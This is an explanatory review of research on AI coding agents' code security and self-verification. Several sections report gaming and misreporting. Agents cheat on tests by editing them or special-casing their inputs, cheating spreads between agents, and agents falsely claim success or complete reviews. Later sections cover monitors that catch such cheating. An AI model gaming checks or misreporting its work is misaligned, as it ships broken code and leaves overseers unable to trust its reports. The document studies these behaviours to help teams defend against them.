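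In all seven model families, the newest models wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did, but some weaknesses came back. In one task, the older models' code searched a text for a user's exact words. Code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships treated the words as a regular expression, a kind of search pattern, which lets an attacker submit one that takes extremely long to match. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat security checks whenever they change models.

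Software libraries with safe defaults also make unreviewed code much more secure, whichever model wrote it. In tasks that involved verifying a signed token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The insecure programs accepted more signing algorithms than they should have. The Python library does not read a token unless the programmer specifies which algorithm to accept, so almost every Python program specified one.

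### From web backends to real vulnerabilities

*BaxBench* (2025), an early benchmark of this kind, has 392 tasks based on 28 web backends, the server programs behind websites and apps. Models write each program from scratch. When *BaxBench* appeared, the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of the programs right, and exploits worked against about half of the correct programs from each model. Lunghi and colleagues' scanners did little better than chance on these applications.

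Agents often change existing projects instead of starting new ones. For SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, started from edits that had repaired real vulnerabilities:

1. They returned to the version of the project just before the repair.
2. One agent removed the vulnerable feature, and another wrote a request for it that did not mention security.
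3. The project's existing tests became the functional tests, and the tests added with the repair became the security tests.
4. They kept a task only if the project without the feature failed both sets of tests, the vulnerable version failed only the security tests, and the repaired version passed both.

The best combination at the time, the agent program SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 57% of the tasks and working, secure code for 11.8%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that hints about likely weaknesses raised security by only about three points and lowered functional scores by as much as seven. The larger gains in Wu and colleagues' experiment may reflect better models, although the tasks and the wording also differed.

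Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents, tested newer agents on an extended version of SusVibes in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions for 55.3% of tasks and solutions that were both working and secure for 7.8%. The leader, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5, scored 84.9% and 24.0%. The share of working solutions that were secure thus rose from 14% to 28%. But because more solutions worked, the share of all tasks that ended in working, insecure code also rose, from about 48% to 61%.

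The version just before a repair can be much newer than the flaw. For *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the edit that introduced each vulnerability, so that agents would face the same situation as the programmer who made the mistake. They started with 4,993 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects but could confirm the original edit for only 254, and further checks left 105 tasks. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both correct and secure for 23.8%.

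*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models and agents only a plain-language description, with no existing code. Its 307 tasks can be solved in any programming language. In a later version of the study, Codex with GPT-5.4 did best. Its Python programs passed all functional tests in 46.7% of the tasks, and all functional and security tests in 24.3%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 passed both sets in only 4.9%.

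Some of these failures are weak evidence about programming ability. Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures by hand, and in 14 the program had returned its answer in a different form from the one the tests expected. The description often didn't specify the form. The security failures they examined were more serious. Nine out of ten programs that mishandled dangerous input did contain a check, but it failed to stop the attack. Someone skimming such code could easily think the author had dealt with security.

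### Flaws that spread from existing code

GPT-5.6 Sol produced secure solutions for 20% of Wu and colleagues' tasks when it filled in individual functions, but for 31% when it rebuilt larger parts of a project. It may have done worse on individual functions because the surrounding code led it back to the original, vulnerable design. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested the influence of existing code directly in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026) by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of other code in the project.

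In the first experiment, agents wrote 96 web backends in a project that already contained up to five other applications, which the new one did not need. The agents did the tasks with secure versions of these applications, with insecure versions, and with none. Insecure applications lowered the share of working and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. The drop is about ten of each agent's 288 attempts, so it could be chance for any single agent, but all three agents changed in the same direction.

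The second experiment found a much larger effect. It used 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred and where similar code existed elsewhere in the project. The agents had to write the missing code in two versions of each task, one where the similar code contained the necessary safety check and one where it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions were secure 91% of the time with the secure example and 42% of the time with the insecure one. Across five models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4.

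The effect in everyday work is probably smaller, because the researchers chose places with a close match elsewhere. They also counted a program as working if it compiled. But the comparison isolates the cause well, because the task and the attack were the same in both versions.

When the researchers asked the agents to follow the project's style, a common request, the gap grew to between 39 and 55 points. Warnings about bugs in existing code or general security reminders reduced it to between 11 and 32 points. In the backend experiment, the warnings also made agents benefit less from good examples, which suggests that the agents relied less on all existing code rather than only the insecure parts.

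When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the error in about 70% of cases. Asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similarly vulnerable code in the project about 76% of the time. But Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the problem unprompted in its final message in only 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

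Sun and colleagues suggest that flaws could accumulate as each new one becomes an example for later work. They tested only one step, so how fast this might happen is unknown. Unreviewed code seems particularly exposed, since nobody reads the original flaw or the copies.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker tried the wrong thing. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the results of such tests as an upper bound on a program's security.

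If the attacks miss even a small share of insecure programs, they can substantially inflate a model's score. Suppose Wu and colleagues' tests detect 90% of the working programs that are insecure. They found 297 such programs for Claude Fable 5, so the true total would be 330. Only 80 of the 410 working programs would then be secure, and the model's score would fall from 25% to 18%.

One flaw can also hide another. In one of Sun and colleagues' applications, a test for poorly protected passwords and other credentials failed to detect them because anyone could already read the data without permission. When a test never found anything, the researchers inserted by hand the flaw it was meant to detect and checked that the test detected it. A team can check its own exploit tests the same way, much as mutation testing checks functional tests.

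**Programs that don't start.** A server that crashes at launch can pass security tests because it cannot leak anything. Before the final selection of tasks, Wu and colleagues ran an agent that changed nothing, which should have failed both sets of tests. It passed at least one set in eight of 762 tasks, mostly because the service could not start and so "trivially" passed the security tests. Wu and colleagues removed these eight tasks. The same effect probably inflates security scores calculated without checking whether the program works. In Patir and colleagues' study, Codex's Python programs passed the security tests in 50.7% of tasks, but more than half of the programs that passed them failed a functional test.

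**Unexpected weaknesses.** A typical task in Wu and colleagues' benchmark has five security tests, which target the vulnerability the project once had. An agent can avoid that flaw, introduce a different one and still have its code counted as secure. Chen and colleagues tried to catch other flaws by scanning new code with Semgrep and labelling it "suspicious" if it raised new alerts. They checked 120 flagged programs by hand and found that about 11% were vulnerable, 39% were risky under certain conditions and 50% were harmless.

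**Tests that reject secure code.** A failed security test proves a flaw only if the test observes a real attack. Wu and colleagues discarded many existing tests that searched the source code for particular words, because a vulnerable program could pass by including the right comment. They also point to a SusVibes test that checks whether a program calls a particular protective function. A program that protects itself in another way could fail this test, although Zhao and colleagues revised such tests where they found them. In *DualGauge*, a small language model judges each run and sometimes marks secure behaviour as insecure.

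**Memorised code.** Public projects may be in a model's training data, which can raise or lower its score. Compagna (2026) reports in *Recall not reasoning* that some agents in Endor Labs' tests scored too high because they recalled the published repair or found traces of it in their working directory. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' experts found failed attempts in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had reproduced the original code along with its vulnerability.

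Researchers repeated runs for Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* and concluded that scores are uncertain by two to three points in either direction, so differences of a few points between agents mean little. The gap between scores for working code and scores for secure code is far larger.

A team has no prepared attacks for its own program. Wu and colleagues had a coding agent draft most of their tests, but five security experts still had to review and correct them. The experts could start from a known vulnerability and its repair, while a team that ships new, unreviewed code has to work out what an attacker might try.

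## Checks the coding agent can see or write itself

The agents in these benchmarks never saw the tests used to grade them. In everyday work, an agent can usually see the scanner's alerts and the project's tests, and it writes more tests of its own. It then revises its code until everything passes. The program may then be correct, but the agent may instead have changed whatever the checks measure without fixing the fault.

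Researchers can score the same programs twice, once with the check the agent was trying to pass and once with a check it had no access to. If only the first score rises, the agent has learned to pass the check without writing more correct code.

### Alerts as feedback

Lunghi and colleagues, whose scanners were poor at picking out insecure programs, also showed the scanners' alerts to the models that wrote the code. In their Steering method, Semgrep checks the program after every line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the model's instructions, and lets the model continue. Another method, Comment, instead adds the alert to the code as a comment. FDSP, an older method, starts once the program is finished. The model turns the scanner's report into several candidate repairs, and the process repeats until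 no alerts remain. The researchers ran FDSP once with Bandit and once with Semgrep.

Testing these methods with three models gave 12 comparisons with unguided code on RiskyPy, the set of tasks that suits scanners best. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and that an independent judge considered secure rose significantly in only two and fell in seven, though none of the falls was significant. With only 73 tasks, the experiment could have missed modest gains, but a team that counted alerts would have greatly overestimated the methods' benefit.

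Both confirmed gains came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. Steering raised its share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%, and its share of working programs without alerts from 10.0% to 57.1%. With steering, the judge rated 78% of the programs secure, up from 54%, but the share that worked fell from 96% to 82%.

Much of the benefit may not require a scanner. In a control condition, the model criticised and revised its own program without seeing any alerts, and 63.5% of the resulting programs worked and were secure. But this self-criticism used 18.3 times as many output tokens as unguided writing, compared with 1.7 times for steering.

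The models handled some alerts better than others. Replacing the standard XML parser with a safer one is a local change, and it helped two of the three models. Removing Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, often means restructuring the program. DeepSeek turned an insecure program into a working, secure one in 21 of 33 such cases and broke none. The two older Qwen models did so in 2 of 82 cases and broke the program in 29.

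Resolving an alert sometimes requires a change that the task forbids. For example, Semgrep flags a network setting that BaxBench requires. The models were instructed to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but they still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases where the unguided program had worked. The resulting server starts normally and raises no alert, but nothing outside the container can reach it, including the exploits, so it looks more secure. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the exploits broke fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that were both working and secure also fell, from 39% to 29%.

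Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that contradict the specification before they reach the model. They also suggest letting the model contest an alert by explaining why the task needs the flagged behaviour. They tested neither idea. Their models also worked without a coding agent's tools, so current agents may be less likely to comply with alerts.

### Feedback from attacks that worked

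A successful attack gives the coding model more information than an alert does. FALCON, the system by Le and colleagues, runs attack scripts and judges the traces. When a script exposes a flaw, the coding model receives the script, a record of what the program did and the reason for the verdict. The model then repairs the program, and FALCON attacks the new version.

Le and colleagues compared this with three other kinds of feedback. They had GPT-5.4-mini write programs and revise them over five rounds, then scored the results with a benchmark's functional and security tests, which were hidden from the model and the feedback systems. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

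| Source of feedback | Programs that the source itself considered secure | Programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL's alerts | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model that read the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| A model that wrote tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With the last two kinds of feedback, the programs appeared to improve but didn't. Surprisingly, the model-written tests didn't help, even though they attacked the running program as FALCON's scripts did. Unlike the scripts, the tests required the model to predict the correct output. When the prediction was wrong, the coding model may have broken a correct program to pass the test.

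The same model wrote the code, devised the attacks and judged the unclear traces, so FALCON's lead cannot be due to a more capable judge. Unlike the other methods' verdicts, FALCON's were based on something the program had actually done.

The gains were much smaller when agents worked on real projects. On the SusVibes tasks, FALCON raised the share of changes that met the security standard by three to five percentage points for each of four models. GPT-5.4's share rose from 20% to 25%. Functional scores also rose slightly.

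Le and colleagues also trained two small models with different security scores as the reward. Each run raised the score it rewarded, but models trained on FALCON's verdicts did better on hidden tests than those trained on a static analyser's verdicts or a learned security score. Combining FALCON with either other reward worked better still.

### What a passing self-test predicts

Most agents test their own code before they finish. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these self-tests reveal. Ten coding agents built 73 features, each in two to ten stages taken from a real project's history. At each stage the agent received a written specification, built on its own earlier code and ran whatever checks it chose. Hidden tests then checked the code, but the agent never saw the results.

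The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of the stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages where the last test run failed and 50.4% of all stages. Comparing agents on the same stage, which removes differences in difficulty, gave a similarly small gap, with 52.9% passing the hidden tests after a successful test run and 47.9% after a failed one.

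A team that merged a stage whenever the agent's own tests passed would merge 738 out of 1,000 stages, and 349 of those would be wrong.

More thorough self-tests helped only a little. When the agent's checks addressed every acceptance criterion in the specification, 54.9% of the stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when the checks addressed only some. A test can address the right requirement but check for the wrong answer, and an agent that misreads a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in both its code and its test.

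To check whether unfair hidden tests could explain the failures, one of the researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent had covered every criterion and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. The agent could have known the expected behaviour in all 60. A specification stated it outright in 34, and it followed from the specifications in 12 and from the existing code in 14. Some failures did not concern behaviour. In 18% of the stages that failed, the hidden tests did not compile with the agent's code, often because the code lacked a function or used a wrong type.

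In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent attributed the failure to something that was unrelated to its change or predated it. The agent could have checked this by running the same test on the code it started from, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

Passing self-tests were least reliable when the previous stage had failed. In those cases, only 24.5% of the stages with passing self-tests passed the hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

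### Mistakes that later work builds on

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found the same weakness in longer sequences of work. They assembled 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten models worked through the chains, starting a new conversation for each request, and weren't told whether the previous request had succeeded. The requests seem to have been easier than FeatureArc's stages, since only 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for the request. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but the failure rate after a passing test run was 8.3%, barely lower than the overall rate.

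In some cases the agent had already seen evidence that its code was failing. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 failed requests from five models. In at least 43 of them, a test that later failed in the hidden check had appeared by name in the agent's own test output, and it was still failing the last time it appeared there. The true number may be higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results.

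More often, the agent's tests did not cover what it broke. In one chain, GPT-5.6 worked on cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function to turn it into a command. Two of them also had to work alone. Request 9 asked for a way to combine all three. The agent, now in a new conversation, searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It found that the previous commit, which was its own work, had only just added the decorators, and concluded there was nothing to preserve. After its rewrite, the two decorators no longer worked alone. All 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed because none covered using them alone. A test saved with request 8 would have caught the error.

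Undetected failures also cause new ones. Three of the models attempted the same requests on the original developers' code and on their own code containing an unnoticed failure. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on their own code. On average, the ten models completed 51% of the chains, although they completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests. Agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a base as human code, so the main problem was the lack of verification.

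### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traced individual repairs to find what made each test pass. The main experiments cover 118 repair attempts by two small open-weight models on 31 tasks.

The clearest example concerns Django, a web framework. Programs often collect output in memory and send it on when they receive a flush command. Django's wrapper for output accepted this command but did not pass it on. The official test for the repair works roughly like this:

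```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("Done")
assert device.was_flushed
```

One model left the flush command broken and made every write flush automatically. The test passes because the writes have already caused the flush that its last line checks for. But calling `flush` still doesn't trigger a flush, and the change causes crashes with output objects that support writing but not flushing, which worked before. The other model repaired the flush command itself. Both repairs pass the official test, although only the second is correct. People wrote this test independently of the agent, but it was still not precise enough to catch the wrong repair.

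In the test runner pytest, both models made the same faulty repair. The code was supposed to find warnings of a given category, including its subcategories, but the new version found only exact matches. It passed the two checks that the models could see but failed the project's broader tests, so running the complete test suite would have been enough to reject it.

Gao also looked at test scripts in which an agent had replaced parts of the program with simplified stand-ins. Five such scripts passed on both the agents' repairs and the unrepaired code. Tests of the real behaviour passed only with the official repair. A test that passes before the repair cannot show that the repair worked, so a team can reject such scripts automatically by also running each new test on the unrepaired code. This would not have exposed the Django error, because the official test fails on the unrepaired code.

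Gao selected these cases to explain how checks can mislead, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

### Deliberate cheating

An agent may also deliberately make a test pass with a wrong result. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat. It alters the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written requirements. The instructions tell agents to follow the requirements, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An honest solution cannot pass the altered tests, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

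GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in real projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the test's inputs as a special case. Giving the models several attempts, with feedback on failed tests, raised their average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% but also raised cheating from 33% to 38%.

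In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied newer models and asked whether agents pick up cheating from each other. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by breaking an explicit rule.

In the first experiment, 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them then cheated.

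The record may have influenced agents because an accepted cheat suggests that the team tolerates cheating, and even a rejected one shows code that passes the faulty test, which no honest solution can do. Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents where nothing had a label and each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

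The wording of the instructions also mattered. Among agents with no examples to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. Many teams probably tell their agents something similar.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem had a faulty test, so the percentages do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary projects. But a repository of unreviewed code is like the shared record in that every merged shortcut remains there as an example of accepted work.

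Agents carried the habit over to new problems mainly within one conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% went on to cheat on the next problem, even though its record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% did so. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new conversation for each task is therefore an easy precaution, although BOBA's agents did this and lost track of what they had built.

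### Hidden and read-only tests

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, because an agent can hardly match a wrong value it has never seen. But the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, probably because tests help clarify vague requirements.

Making the tests read-only restored this performance and stopped agents from editing them. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by editing tests, but agents could still write code that special-cased the tests.

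A team can let the agent read some tests and hide others for the final decision. StrongDM, which forbids human review, relies on hidden scenarios. A team that hides tests also has to decide how much to tell the agent when one fails.

Cuadron and Gupta found that even a minimal message helps. When they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. A fresh start on the same code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the message itself. However, repairs sometimes damaged other parts of the program, and the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke rose by three to nine percentage points. The same hidden tests triggered the message and scored the result, which could inflate the measured gain, but being told only that verification failed gives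 an agent little to exploit.

Telling the agent once which tests failed led it to fix about as many errors as rejecting its code three times without naming the tests. Naming them also reveals part of the hidden test set, so a team that does this regularly would need other tests for the final decision.

Hidden tests may themselves be wrong. Of the 4,787 failed requests in the main BOBA runs, one model picked out 1,733 that might be the benchmark's fault, including some it could not explain. A second model re-ran these and attributed 795, about one in six of all failures, to tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. These labels come from models and are only indicative. Occasional wrong rejections did little harm in another experiment, where randomly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points.

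### Tests by another author

A test hidden from the agent can still be wrong, so it also matters whether the test's author is independent of the code. In 46 of the 60 stages that Wang and colleagues checked, an independent author could have derived the expected behaviour from the specifications alone. In the other 14, the author would also have had to know the existing project.

Patir and colleagues used tests of this kind in *DualGauge*. Language models drafted functional and security tests from each task's description, and people checked and extended them. The coding agents were given only the descriptions, and two of the three did worse than a comparable model that wrote the program without an agent's tools. The researchers suggest that agents depend on the feedback that existing code and tests usually provide.

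The evidence for having a separate author write the tests is still mostly indirect. Independent hidden tests caught many errors that the agents' own tests had missed, and tests generated from faulty code detect fewer faults. But none of these experiments compared an agent using its own tests with one using a second author's tests on the same task. Le and colleagues' result is also evidence against simply asking a model for tests with expected results, although in their study the same model had also written the code.

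### A second model as reviewer

Using a different model to judge the code is easy, but the results are poor when the model only reviews a finished change. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of ten models 2,180 implementations to review, half of them correct. The models were right 53% of the time on average, only slightly better than guessing. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

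Models are better at recognising cheating, at least in small programs. Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. Zhong and colleagues tested monitors that detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% in larger projects.

FALCON improved code even though the same model did all the work. A second model therefore seems more useful for trying to break the running program than for reading the code. It may matter less whether that model differs from the one that wrote the code, though Le and colleagues did not test this directly.

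### Letting the agent report a faulty test

Agents cheat less when they have an honest way to stop. Zhong and colleagues told agents to flag a task for human attention if they found an error in it, and flagging ended the task immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory project tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

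Stricter instructions alone were less dependable. Telling GPT-5 to stop when a test was wrong reduced cheating from 92% to 1% on short problems, but similar wording reduced it only from 66% to 54% in real projects.

Agents can also warn each other. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. The warning has to come early, because once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

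Someone also has to act on the agents' reports of faulty tests. If a team that ships unread code ignores these reports, the tests stay faulty and the next agent faces the same choice.

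## Studies of what agents say about their own work

When nobody reads an agent's code, its report is often the only account of the change that anyone sees. In one real session, a developer asked a coding agent to repair a server that kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The agent had made the edit, but when the developer restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The agent examined the routine only after the developer objected. The routine was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

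In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied how often coding agents' reports on their own work are wrong, and in what ways. They compared each report with the agent's own record of the conversation, edits, commands and outputs that came before it.

### Two samples from real sessions

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent sessions that developers record with a logging tool and publish alongside their code. As of September 2026, it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, *SWE-chat*, 2026). Yang and colleagues drew two separate samples from it.

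The first sample consists of claims that agents later admitted were wrong. It comes from 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Yang and colleagues kept a claim only if the user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem, which left 395 claims. They could not tell from the records what had happened in 56 of these cases, so they sorted the other 339 into categories.

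This sample shows the kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, but not how often they make them, because it contains only problematic claims. It also favours errors that users can notice. A developer soon finds out that a page still doesn't work, but may never test the agent's explanation of why it broke.

To measure how often unfaithful claims occurred, the researchers randomly selected 500 other sessions and took one report from each where they could. They removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier records, and another checked the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because a test was missing.

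Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 33% to 42%.

The 37% figure counts a wrong number in an otherwise accurate report as well as a false statement that a fix is in production, so it does not mean that 37% of the tasks failed. Most individual claims were sound. The study's published percentages imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims it used to test a detector, or about one in five, were unfaithful.

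The reported rate could be too low or too high. Abandoned sessions may leave no logs, so the worst failures may be missing. The total also includes reports with claims that Yang and colleagues could not settle, which lowers the rate, but strict annotators raise it. Checking someone else's labels is also a weaker safeguard than labelling the same reports independently. The sample may be unrepresentative too, because the developers are early adopters who work in public repositories, and about 69% of SWE-chat comes from a single agent program, Claude Code. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their 435 reports, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

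### What the agents got wrong

| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to expect all results, but the page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without any test that isolated it |
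| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories. Two authors independently assigned the 11 narrower subtypes, and their agreement averaged 0.757, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but the classification of individual claims could still be disputed.

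Overstated success took three forms. In 110 claims, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. One agent, for example, replaced a text field in a form with a drop-down menu and reported that "All changes are in place", but two other controls on the same page still used text fields. In 71 claims, the agent said its code would behave a certain way under a condition that the code did not handle. In 56, it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result, as the agent with the missing tables did.

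The agents in these cases had usually done some real work, so an auditor who looks only for invented commands or edits would miss most of the problems.

### True evidence for a false claim

One user asked an agent to resolve the conflicts in a pull request from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the fork. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which changed nothing. It eventually found that it had been pushing to the wrong repository, pushed the merge to the fork and confirmed that the pull request could merge cleanly.

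In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health result it had was for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and that the new one had not started.

The evidence was genuine in both cases. The 225 tests would have passed again if rerun, and another health check might well have found the old server healthy. Comparing commit hashes would have exposed both errors, because the latest commit in the pull request was not the agent's merge and the commit in the health result was not the fix. Each comparison takes seconds and doesn't require reading any code.

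Agents can also misread a real result. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean". The line shows that the checker ran and changed nothing, but it can appear alongside error messages, which the filter would have removed. A later run found a formatting error.

In another case, the agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that the plugin extends. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have faithfully reported that the plugin started with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

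An agent's statement that it ran the tests is similarly weak evidence. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two coding agents ran the test suite before all 288 of their final messages, so running the tests could not distinguish good work from bad. In FeatureArc, self-tests also barely predicted whether the agents would pass hidden tests.

### The cost of a challenge

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after users challenged a claim. On average, a case took 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times leave out the pauses in which the user read, thought or tested the program, so users probably spent longer than the figures show.

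Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. The faulty software probably annoyed them too, so the false report may not explain the whole difference.

All of these figures come from errors that somebody noticed. Baumann and colleagues report that users in SWE-chat correct, reject or interrupt their agents in about half of all turns. A team that ships unread code has nobody doing this, so an error in an agent's report may go unnoticed until the code fails in production. The error may also mislead the next agent, which often relies on earlier reports to learn what has been done.

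### Claims of success after failure

Yang and colleagues had to reconstruct what happened from records, but in a benchmark, a program can check whether the agent succeeded and compare the result with what the agent claimed. Advani (2026) made this comparison for two benchmarks in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, using the term "false success" for cases where an agent fails a task but claims to have completed it.

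In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. An airline agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. The agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 attempts, and 616 of the failures were such false successes (36% of failures and 6% of all attempts). False successes made up nearly half of the failures for the airline and the shop, but only 3% for the telephone company, where the simulated customer could check the result. Independent checking may therefore discourage false claims, but with only one such setting, its effect cannot be separated from other differences between the tasks.

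AppWorld's agents operate simulated apps for shopping, music and payments by writing code. At the end, some of them record success or failure in a database, which gives an unambiguous claim to check. Among 1,879 failed attempts with such a record, Advani found that the agents had recorded success in 1,425 (76%). These agents used old models such as GPT-4o, and Advani had to leave out agents that always record success, because their claims contain no information.

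In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents built on more recent models finish long but feasible reviews. They asked agents to review every file in a project or a set of documents, all of which fitted into each model's context window. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

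Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 reviews (67.9%). They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

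This matters for companies that replace human review with AI review, because a reviewer agent's finding of "no problems" is a report on its own work. But the percentages apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put Claude models at a disadvantage.

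Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. A team with limited time should therefore check claims of success first.

### Changes over time

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 real sessions, including those in an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting was involved in 22.58% of them. Between February 2025 and April 2026, this share rose, while the number of episodes per user message fell.

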